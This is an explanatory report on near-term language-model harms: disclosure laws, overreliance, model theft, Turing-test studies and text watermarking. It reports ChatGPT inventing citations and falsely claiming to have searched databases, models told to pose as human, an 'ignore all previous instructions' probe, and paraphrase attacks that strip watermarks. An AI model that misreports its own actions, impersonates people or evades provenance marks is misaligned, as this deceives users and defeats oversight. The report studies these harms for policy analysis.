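# Near-term harms from large language models: disclosure, overreliance and theft

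## How the three risks entered the policy debate

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text, code or actions. Since 2023, witnesses before the US Congress have named three risks of such models: people may not know that they are dealing with a machine, they may accept its wrong answers, and someone may steal or copy the model. These risks are "near-term" only in the sense that they can arise with models that already exist. The term does not indicate how large the damage would be or when it would occur, and a thief who takes a model this year may do harm with it much later.

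### How a model learns, and where it runs

The idea is older than the electronic computer. Russell, in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, which the Berkeley computer scientist wrote for the Senate in July 2023, credits the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov with starting the study of language models in 1913, when Markov worked out the statistics of consecutive letters in *Eugene Onegin*. A language model gives a probability to any sequence of words, and the rules of probability let it do so one word at a time:

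P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given the words before it. A program that can compute these factors can also write by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text, and starting again with the longer text.

The simplest language model predicts each word from only the one before it. It is trained by counting how often one word follows another. For example, "birthday" follows "happy" far more often than "under" does. Russell notes that text from such a model hardly looks like English. A model that uses the previous three words produces passable grammar but keeps changing topic. The 2023 version of ChatGPT used about the previous 3,000 words, according to OpenAI, and its output stayed coherent over many paragraphs.

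A large model calculates its probabilities with a neural network, because almost no sequence of 3,000 words ever occurs twice and so counting sequences would not work. The network is in effect a huge circuit with adjustable numbers, called weights (Russell calls them parameters). During training the developer repeatedly runs text through the network, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. This happens an enormous number of times. In practice the unit is the token, which may be a whole word, part of a word or a single symbol. Russell put the ChatGPT of the time at 175 billion weights and several hundred billion words of training text. By April 2026 the training text for leading models ran to trillions of words, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*.

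Two more phases turned this text predictor into ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trained it on many thousands of conversations between pairs of paid people, one of whom played the machine and answered politely and helpfully. After that phase, the system tended to respond to text that looked like a question with text that looked like an answer. In the last phase, reinforcement learning from human feedback, thousands of people ranked possible answers on qualities such as accuracy and politeness, and the system learned from the rankings what a good answer looks like. Russell judged that this made harmful answers rarer but did not eliminate them.

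A trained language model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and the computers to run it has the model. Developers can keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through an interface, the API, which returns answers but never the weights. Or they can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023), the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, wrote that the company offered its most capable models only as a service, which let it watch for misuse and act on it.

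This way of learning also explains how a model can write fluently and still be wrong. The first phase of training rewards the model for predicting the likely next word. That word is usually right when the training text covers a subject well, but when coverage is thin the model still produces an answer in the same assured style. Altman told the Senate that the models did not look answers up in a database and that the most likely words might not be the most accurate. He noted an exception that already existed in 2023, a browsing feature that let ChatGPT summarise web pages it had found. He also said GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor to produce factual content.

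Hallucination is false content that a model presents as fact. Russell describes a medical researcher who asked ChatGPT how common adverse drug events from opioids were. ChatGPT produced an entirely believable summary that cited four publications. Three of them did not support the claims, and the fourth did not exist, though its supposed authors were real people. When the researcher asked for confirmation, ChatGPT apologised for a bad link and supplied a new citation. Pressed again, it said it had searched the academic databases and could not find the article. It had no internet connection at the time, so the search was also made up. Each reply was what a helpful assistant would plausibly write at that point. Cases like this led Russell to suspect that ChatGPT was not drawing on a coherent picture of the world when it answered, though he called the evidence anecdotal, and it concerned the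 models of 2023.

### The hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the first of a series of hearings on AI. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that the chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing a statement in what sounded like his own voice. Software had cloned the voice from his Senate speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. He said afterwards that anyone listening from home might have thought it was him.

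Two of the three witnesses asked for a rule that people be told when they are talking to an AI. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, also wanted consumers to have a way to reach a real person instead. "No person anywhere should be tricked into interacting with an AI system," she said. Altman was answering a question from Senator Josh Hawley about elections, and he worried that a model could persuade voters one at a time, in conversation. He wanted the rule to cover content too, so that people could recognise a generated image wherever it appeared. He thought the new problem would be much like that of edited photographs "on steroids", but he expected people to adapt, as they had when they learned to distrust those photographs.

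Interaction disclosure is the duty to tell a person that they are communicating with an AI system. Content marking is the separate duty to attach a visible or machine-readable sign to text, images or sound that AI has made. A chatbot can identify itself as AI at the start of a conversation and still write an essay that carries no mark.

Disclosure is a remedy, and the risk lies in its absence. A person who takes a machine for a human being may extend trust, or money, that they would otherwise have withheld. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the third witness, expected criminals to make "counterfeit people", a phrase he credited to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Support for disclosure was broad. Brookings' *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023), published the next day, called it surprising that nearly all the lawmakers and witnesses, including industry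 leaders, wanted tougher requirements. However, none of the witnesses offered evidence that a notice works.

People can know they are talking to a machine and still trust it too much. This second risk came up when Blumenthal proposed something like nutrition labels for models, with independent laboratories to test their accuracy. Altman liked the idea. He thought users were fairly sophisticated and knew they had to check what a model told them, but he worried that as models got better, users might bring less and less of their "own discriminating thought process" to the answers. Presumably, a user who finds an error every few questions keeps checking, but one who has seen two hundred good answers in a row stops and misses the next error. If Altman was right, greater accuracy makes errors rarer but each remaining error more dangerous, and which effect is larger is an empirical question. Altman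 gave no data to support his forecast.

Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong or giving a model a task that it should not have. Marcus cited a case in which a chatbot generated a sexual harassment accusation against a law professor, with a reference to a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Another system gave a user posing as a 13-year-old girl advice on how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. In a third case, an open-source model seemed to have played a part in a person's decision to take their own life. Marcus also worried that models would give people a mix of good and bad medical and psychiatric advice. In a small test, Senator Amy Klobuchar's staff asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Minnesota, and the draft sent voters to a made-up address.

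The cases differ. The law professor did not rely on a model's output himself, but was harmed because other people might. The chatbot that coached the supposed child gave bad advice, which is a different failure from stating a falsehood. In each case, though, someone could act on a model's output before anyone checked it. At the hearing, Altman had attributed the problem to users' habits, while Marcus attributed it to the systems' "inherent unreliability", and these diagnoses call for different remedies.

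No one at the May hearing discussed the theft of models. The closest remark was Altman's suggestion that developers test whether a model can copy itself onto other computers. His written testimony said more about theft in a section on cybersecurity, which drew no questions. He wrote that OpenAI offered its most powerful models as services "in part to protect its intellectual property" and gave the weights only to its partner Microsoft. The company had also built controls against insiders and against exfiltration, the copying of models or data out of the systems meant to hold them. In 2023, OpenAI framed theft mostly as a business risk.

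### Theft and the "right to know" in July 2023

The framing changed at the subcommittee's hearing on 25 July. The witnesses were Russell, the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

On disclosure, Russell went further than anyone had in May. He asked for an "absolute right to know" whether one is interacting with a person or a machine. In writing, he added that online identity checks might also have to improve, because this right does little to stop a machine from impersonating a specific person. Klobuchar said small banks feared calls that imitate a granddaughter's voice and ask for money. Such a caller is already breaking the law and is unlikely to obey a disclosure rule. Bengio said the matter had become pressing because systems like ChatGPT had improved so much that it was becoming difficult to tell whether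 one was dealing with a human or a machine.

Amodei supplied the vocabulary that much of the later debate has used. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the risks of AI into three groups by time:

| Group | When | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Present already, or imminent | Privacy, copyright, bias, factual accuracy, misinformation |
| Medium-term | Two to three years from 2023 | Misuse of models with strong scientific skills, above all in biology |
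| Long-term | Unspecified | Loss of control over highly autonomous systems |

Wrong answers fall in the first group. Theft is in none of the groups, but Amodei raised it in his policy recommendations as a weak point in the supply chain that runs from chip-making equipment through chips to trained models, which are "vulnerable to 'export' through cybertheft or uncontrolled release". He asked that developers of the most capable models be required to store them under strict cybersecurity standards. His reason concerned the second group of risks. Anthropic had trained its model to refuse dangerous requests about biology and had built systems to catch users who tried anyway, but a bad actor could get around both safeguards by stealing a model from a company's servers. Theft itself needs no breakthrough, but the worst use of a stolen model may require one, so theft is near-term in a weaker sense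 than the other two risks.

The spoken exchange about theft was short and arose from a question about something else. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, recorded Hawley asking whether the United States should restrict components made in China. Amodei answered that he knew little about that and would rather think "in the other direction", about where American products end up. He said a company might spend millions, someday billions, of dollars on training a model and would not want a state, a criminal or a rogue organisation to steal it and use it irresponsibly. Hawley then returned to chips and Taiwan.

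Later in the session Blumenthal raised the open release of models. He and Hawley had written to Meta about Llama, a language model whose first version had leaked. He also mentioned Stable Diffusion, an image generator that a group of people had modified to produce sexual images of others without their consent. Amodei then explained that a company that runs its own model can cut off a user or change what the model will do after it discovers misuse. Once others have the weights, he said, "there's no ability to do that". Bengio had said earlier that training a large model cost perhaps a hundred million dollars, but tuning a finished one for a new purpose, such as trolling, was very cheap.

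Amodei thought the risks from the open models released by then were relatively limited, and that small and medium-sized open models might well do more good than harm. He was concerned about where open release was heading. He and Altman both sell access to closed models, so the arrangement they considered secure was also the profitable one for them. That does not make the argument wrong, and Bengio, who described himself as a lifelong advocate of open source, largely agreed with it.

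### Two meanings of "disclosure", and the theft question in 2026

Witnesses at these hearings used "disclosure" for two largely unrelated things, telling users that AI is involved and telling governments or other outsiders about the model. When Senator John Kennedy asked Montgomery in May what she meant by transparency, she spoke only of the second, describing disclosure of the training data, the model and how it performs. Altman wrote of "disclosure practices" for systems that would need a licence under his proposals. In July Blumenthal observed that an aviation failure produces an incident report, while an AI company that discovers something alarming in its model need not tell anyone. All three witnesses favoured a duty to report.

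A statute may require a developer to give its test results to the government, or it may require a chatbot or automated phone system to tell people that it is AI. Meeting one requirement does not provide the information covered by the other.

On 22 April 2026 the full Judiciary Committee held a hearing devoted to theft, titled "Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation". One of its witnesses was Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Amodei had mentioned theft only in passing, but Toner described what could be stolen in detail. She divided an AI company's secrets into the models themselves and the three things that go into them: algorithms, data and hardware. She ranked the weights of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, as the first thing to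 protect. A leading model's weights probably take up several terabytes, which makes stealing them "non-trivial but possible". The thief gets the model's abilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs, and can alter the model at will.

Toner also cited past thefts. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took information about how the company builds its technology. In January 2026 a jury found Linwei Ding, who had worked at Google, guilty of economic espionage, the first such verdict in a case about AI; much of what he took concerned Google's AI chips. About two weeks before the hearing, hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US developers. These cases involved algorithms, hardware and data, but none was a theft of a frontier model's weights, so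 they are better evidence that AI companies can be breached than of how likely the worst case is.

Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, prompted much of this attention. Three US companies had recently accused Chinese firms of doing it on a large scale. Toner treated distillation as one threat among several and warned against diverting resources from the others.

Toner also saw that concern about theft could undermine the second kind of disclosure, because it gives a company with secrets to protect a ready reason to tell the government and the public nothing. She answered that the information outsiders need barely overlaps with the information a competitor would pay for. Outsiders most need things like test results for dangerous capabilities, the goals a developer trains its models to pursue, and the reasons it considers its precautions sufficient, while a competitor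 would pay for the weights, the training recipes and the full datasets. A company can show sensitive material to the government alone, or to an auditor who works on its premises under a confidentiality agreement. She also pointed out that spies can already reach the secrets a company refuses to share, because they are stored on its own systems.

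## Telling people that they are talking to a machine

### Whether people can tell for themselves

A duty to disclose matters most where people cannot tell on their own that they are talking to a machine. Researchers measure whether people can tell with the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In its standard form, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then picks the one that seems human. If judges pick the machine about half the time, they are doing no better than chance.

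An easier version of the Turing test gives the judge only one partner. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had people chat for five minutes with either a human or a program. Participants mistook GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and recognized real humans only 67% of the time. They mistook ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for a human 22% of the time. This version is weak because a judge who assumes every partner is human will pass every machine.

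Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the harder version of the test, with first results in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, who took turns as judge and as human contestant in 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Some models got only background on the game and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also got the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a later run with 205 people, every game lasted fifteen minutes, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired.

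| System | Instructions | Game length | Judges picked it over the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Bare | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Bare | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Bare | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
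| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 15 minutes | 17% |

A score of 73% means the judges did worse than they would have by guessing. They had an idea of how a human writes, and GPT-4.5 with a persona matched it better than the humans did. Without the persona, the same model lost most of its games. Whether a model passes therefore depends heavily on who writes its instructions. However, Jones called it "relatively easy" to write ones that work, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

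Age, knowledge of language models and frequent chatbot use did not consistently predict, across the groups, how accurately judges told people from machines. The judges who did best typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In May 2026 they ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2, letting the model write its own role instructions from the description given to the human players. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who went by language did worst, largely because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Those who probed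 for the known limits of language models did better. The sample is too small to rule out that judges are right about two times in three.

In both experiments the judges knew that one partner was a machine and were trying to find it, which ordinary users seldom do. But the models had instructions to deceive, and Jones and Bergen note that a model with no such instructions would fail by admitting it is an AI. The experiments therefore show what a company or a swindler could do with a chatbot, but not how often people mistake ordinary chatbots for humans.

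### What triggers the duty

Legislators have tied the duty to disclose to different events. California's first bot law, SB 1001, took effect in July 2019 and depends on intent to deceive. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, if the user also intends to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. A company probably doesn't break the law if its bot merely never mentions that it is a bot, and anyone who discloses the bot is not liable. A bill to amend the law, the California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

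Several newer American laws require disclosure when people are likely to mistake a chatbot for a human, whatever the company intended. SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The operator must give a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) apply much the same test to any chatbot that deals with consumers in trade. California's Right to Human Customer Service Act, AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2026, also uses much the same test. It covers customer service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026).

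This trigger is a problem because it makes the company judge how convincing its own product is. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in 36% of games with one set of instructions and 73% with another, so testing the underlying model would show very little about how convincing the product is. The company would have to test the finished chatbot, with its name, picture and manner of writing, and test it again after every change.

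Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious to someone reasonably well informed and observant. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". The exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game, but not a helpdesk chatbot on a website.

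The disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, did not change that date, but it gave providers of existing generative systems until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to mark their output in machine-readable form. Both duties can apply to the same chatbot, in which case the extension covers only the marking.

A law could also require disclosure only when the user asks. The Commission requires disclosure on request in addition to the opening notice. Disclosure on request would work poorly on its own. Judges in the five-minute Turing tests asked outright whether their partner was human in only 19% of games, although finding out was their whole task, and a customer seeking a refund has less reason to ask.

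For children, New York bans certain chatbot features instead of requiring a notice. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), bars chatbot operators from offering minors a list of "unsafe" features. The first is output suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or has human emotions, so displaying a notice would not make it lawful for a chatbot to tell a 14-year-old that it missed her.

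S9051B joins many other chatbot bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 in 37 states that year. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared the twelve companion laws that states had passed by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. They found that all twelve require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. This slightly overstates California's law, which requires the notice for adults only if a reasonable person would be misled. Washington's law goes furthest because it also requires operators to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human to users of any age.

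### Who owes the notice, and what counts as one

The duty falls on different companies in different places, and the penalties vary even more.

| Law | Applies from | Who owes the duty | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | July 2019 | Anyone who uses a bot to deceive for a sale or a vote | The law gives individuals no right to sue |
| Maine's chatbot statute | 2025 | Anyone who uses a chatbot in trade with consumers | Breach of the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act |
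| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | Providers of AI systems that converse with people | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California AB 1609 | January 2027 | Businesses with over $500 million in annual US revenue | Up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one |
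| New York S9051B | January 2027 | Operators of chatbots that give ongoing, adaptive responses | Up to $25,000 per violation |

For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the European maximum is €60 million. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two European limits. The American sums are much smaller, but they may multiply, because AB 1609 does not specify whether a thousand conversations without a notice are one violation or a thousand. Only a public prosecutor can bring a case under AB 1609, whereas SB 243 lets users sue if the violation injured them. SB 1001 gives people no right to sue, but Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* noted that they might try to use California's general unfair competition law instead.

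In the EU, the provider of an AI system must build the notice into the product. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. This rule makes sense for a ready-made chatbot, because one vendor can add the notice for thousands of shops. It works less well for AI agents, programs that book tables, negotiate or send emails on someone's behalf, because the provider can't foresee whom they will contact. The Commission says the provider should instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. The agent should also name the person it is acting for.

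None of these laws prescribes an exact sentence. Most American texts ask for something "clear and conspicuous", and AB 1609 adds that the notice must come in the medium of the conversation, so a telephone bot has to speak it. The European Commission is more specific about what fails:

- a line in the terms and conditions
- a watermark that the user cannot perceive
- the bare word "assistant"
- a general statement that "services on this website use AI"
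- a technical remark that the system uses a large language model, with no explanation of what that means for the user

"You are interacting with an AI system", displayed prominently before the first exchange, is enough in most cases.

The requirement to repeat the disclosure changed more than any other part of SB 243 as the bill passed through the legislature. An early draft, which Legiplex reproduces, required a notice for every user at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours after that. The final law keeps the three-hour reminder only for users the operator knows are minors. It tells them that the chatbot is not human and suggests that they take a break. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening would get the basic disclosure but might never see the reminder.

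The Commission sets no interval for reminders, but it considers periodic ones likely to be necessary where children, older people or people in distress use a system, where the system gives financial, legal or health advice, and where users may become attached to it. Part of its reasoning is that people who know they are dealing with AI can judge how far to trust the answers, so the European duty is also meant to reduce overreliance.

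### A customer service bot that nobody questions

Suppose a retailer with $2 billion in annual US revenue runs a chat window where a language model answers customers under the name "Emma", with a photograph of a woman. A customer writes that a parcel is late. The model apologises, traces the parcel and offers a refund. The customer never asks who or what Emma is.

If the customer is in Germany, the notice must appear before or with Emma's first message, even though nobody asked. The retailer must provide the notice if it had Emma built and runs it under its own name. If the retailer instead bought a finished product that a vendor sells under the vendor's name, the vendor must provide it.

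In Maine the retailer must also tell customers that they are talking to a bot, because the bot's human name, photograph and fluent replies may well mislead a reasonable consumer. The bill's sponsor, Kuhn, had customer service in mind, and said in a statement from the Maine House Democrats that consumers deserve "open and honest communications" in such exchanges. If the retailer renamed the bot "ParcelBot" and removed the photograph, it could argue that no notice was necessary.

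In California, the retailer does not have to disclose during 2026 that Emma is a machine. SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service, and SB 1001 does not apply because Emma isn't trying to sell anything or win a vote. From January 2027, AB 1609 requires a notice if a reasonable person is likely to be misled, and it forbids the retailer from ever presenting Emma as human. A competitor with $400 million in revenue would be too small for the law to cover. AB 1609 also exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, as well as consumer reporting agencies.

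AB 1609 also requires the retailer, if a customer asks during business hours, to make a good-faith effort to connect them to a human within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. Christina Montgomery of IBM had asked the Senate in 2023 for such a way for people to reach a human.

New York's S9051B would not require Emma to identify itself. It exempts customer service bots, but only if they are unable to respond on other topics. This exemption depends on what the bot can do, rather than on what the company uses it for, as in California's SB 243. A retailer that builds Emma by adding a few instructions to a general-purpose model could therefore lose the exemption if a customer gets Emma to talk about loneliness. Even then, the retailer's duty would be to keep Emma from seeming human to minors, and a notice alone would not satisfy it.

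Most of the other companion laws also exclude Emma. In Tobey and colleagues' list of twelve, only Hawaii's law has no exception for business uses, so whether it covers Emma depends on whether its definition of a companion includes a bot that traces parcels.

A customer's right to know that they are talking to a machine depends on where they are, even if the bot and the conversation are identical. A customer in Berlin has this right, one in Portland, Maine, probably has it, and one in Los Angeles will get it in January.

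### Objections and replies

A common complaint about notices is that people stop seeing them, as they do with cookie banners. The Commission itself warns of "banner blindness", and asks for one prominent notice in most conversations, with reminders kept for the riskier ones. That seems sensible, but neither the guidelines nor the statutes rest on measurements of how quickly chatbot users start to ignore a notice. This complaint is also weaker against the first notice than against later ones, because the first tells people something they may not know. Separate experiments examine what people then do with the information, and whether they trust or obey the machine less.

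American companies can also object on free-speech grounds, since the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things. The standard reply relies on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertisements. The Court held that a state may require businesses to include purely factual and uncontroversial information in their advertising, if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A requirement to disclose "This is an AI system" seems to meet that test easily. A duty to label bots that argue about elections is harder to defend under *Zauderer*, because political argument gets stronger protection than advertising.

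S9051B is more open to legal challenge than any of the notice laws because it restricts what a chatbot may express to a minor, including "personal opinions" and flattery, while they only require the operator to add a fact. Popular AI (2026) points out in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* that an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety. The enacted version drops that qualification and defines no threshold. Read literally, it might make it unlawful for a homework chatbot to tell a minor "that's a smart question." Supporters can answer that the law protects children and that the attorney general may issue rules to clarify it, but a court could still find the wording too broad.

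The same law allows an operator to offer the restricted features only to people it has determined to be adults. A user's own statement counts only if the user admits to being a minor, so adults who want a companion with a human personality may have to prove their age. However, operators must offer more than one method, including one that needs no government identification or preserves anonymity, and they must delete the data after the check unless another law requires them to keep it. An operator can also avoid the checks by removing the restricted features for everyone, including adults.

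The bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, justified it by the "tragic outcomes" of some children's relationships with companion chatbots, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. Use among teenagers is widespread. Popular AI cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of 1,060 American teenagers had tried an AI companion, although such a survey can't show harm. The Business Council of New York State argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the state was moving too fast, because its earlier companion law, which already requires notices, had been in force for less than six months. The council also objected to letting private parties sue and seek punitive damages. The enacted version leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

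California had a similar argument a year earlier. Newsom signed SB 243 and on the same day vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless certain harms were unforeseeable. He thought the bill was so broad that it might amount to a ban on children's use of conversational bots (DLA Piper, 2025). He promised to work on a new law in 2026, and California has since enacted one that includes age assurance and documented risk assessments, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*.

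An operator can show everyone a notice, and keep its chatbot from ever suggesting it is human, without knowing anything about its users. Age checks become necessary when legislators give children stronger protection than adults, because the operator then has to find out who is a child. SB 243 avoids the checks by protecting only minors whom the operator knows to be minors, which gives operators a reason not to find out. Colorado and Georgia have tried to prevent this by requiring commercially reasonable methods of estimating age, though Georgia requires them only in proportion to the risk that a user will reach sexually explicit features.

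## Marking text as machine-written

When someone pastes a chatbot's answer into an essay, a product review or a letter to a newspaper, the notice in the chat window doesn't reach the next reader. To make the text traceable, a developer can hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in the choice of words, or attach a signed record to the file. If the developer has done neither, a reader can run a detector that guesses from the style whether a machine wrote the text.

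### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a method that researchers still use as a baseline. It leaves the model alone and changes only how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities:

1. The program uses the previous token and a secret key to set a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the whole vocabulary, often 50,000 tokens or more, into a green list and a red list. The green share is γ.
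3. The program adds a constant, δ, to the model's score for every green token, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token.
4. The new token produces a new split, and the cycle starts again.

With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. When two words fit equally well and only one is green, the program picks the green one 88% of the time. When only one word fits, little changes. If the model gives "Obama" a 99% chance after "Barack", and "Obama" is red, the program still picks it at least 93% of the time. Readers don't notice the difference, but a text of a few hundred tokens ends up with many more green ones than it otherwise would.

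Detection requires the key but not the model. The detector rebuilds the split before every token and counts the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will land on green by chance about γ of the time. The detector therefore computes how many standard deviations G lies above that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Take a text of 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, with half the vocabulary green and 130 green tokens. Chance predicts 100, so

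z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged any text that scored above 4, which unmarked text should do about three times in 100,000. The detector flags this text but would not have flagged one with 128 green tokens. In their own test, 200-token passages from a small model averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. Most of those it missed were passages the model had more or less memorised from human writing, which left it little choice of words.

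The formula slightly underestimates false alarms because it approximates an exact count with a normal curve. For 130 green tokens out of 200, the curve gives odds of about 1 in 90,000, while the exact coin-toss calculation gives about 1 in 75,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also reported real false-alarm rates consistently above the formula's. Repetition also causes errors. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human biographer who writes the name forty times adds forty green tokens to the count. Counting each pair of tokens only once fixes this.

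### Google's tournament

SynthID-Text, Google's watermark, chooses each token by a knockout tournament instead of adding a bonus to green tokens. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with three rounds in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The key and the last four tokens determine three random functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. The program then draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may take several of the eight places. It pairs them off, and the token in each pair with the higher score on the first function advances, with ties broken at random. The second function decides the next round and the third decides the final, whose winner becomes the next token. Google's experiments mostly used 30 rounds.

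To check a text, the detector averages the scores of its tokens over all the functions. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. In a single match between two different tokens, at least one scores 1 in three cases out of four, so the winners average 0.75. But if one token has all the probability, both candidates are that token, and the average drops back to 0.5. The tournament, like the green list, can't mark text at these points. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models, and models trained on human feedback, tend to concentrate more of the probability on a single token. Text from these models may therefore be harder to watermark.

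The tournament's main advantage over the green list is text quality. A green list pushes the model towards words it would otherwise have used less often. In a tournament with two candidates per match, each token wins exactly as often as the model would have chosen it without the watermark, averaged over the random settings. Google tested this on about 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot, some watermarked and some not. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down differed by at most 0.02 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. In a separate test on a smaller model, the tournament added about 0.6% to the time per token. Google then switched the watermark on for Gemini, so speed and quality are no longer good reasons for a large provider to refuse to watermark its text.

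### Editing, paraphrase and translation

Removing a watermark by changing single words takes many edits. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a 1,000-token text made up entirely of green tokens. An editor who knows the lists changes 200 of them. Each change can turn two tokens red, the new one and the next one, whose list depends on it. That still leaves 600 green tokens and a z-score of about 6.3, high enough to detect the watermark.

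A paraphrase replaces most of the token pairs, so the share of green tokens falls back towards chance. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) cites WaterPark, a 2025 comparison of ten watermarks. In that comparison, moderate paraphrasing cut SynthID-Text's detection rate from 99.8% to 49.8%, and a single rewrite by ChatGPT brought every watermark's detection rate below 30%.

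Tamim and Khan's own experiment, which tested two green-list watermarks and an open-source version of SynthID-Text, produced results that look even worse. Among texts that the detectors had initially caught, paraphrasing made the green-list watermarks undetectable every time and SynthID-Text's undetectable in 58 cases out of 59. These figures deserve less weight than they seem to, because the detectors had caught only 20 of the 90 original texts, so all 200 paraphrases behind the figures came from at most 20 originals. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had caught nearly everything with the same basic method, so the watermarks in this experiment were probably weak even before paraphrasing. Google's own system may also do better than the open-source version.

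The low starting rate still means that a detection rate from one model may not hold for another. WaterPark also found that, under the same attack, green-list detection was 85.8% on one model and 33.4% on another.

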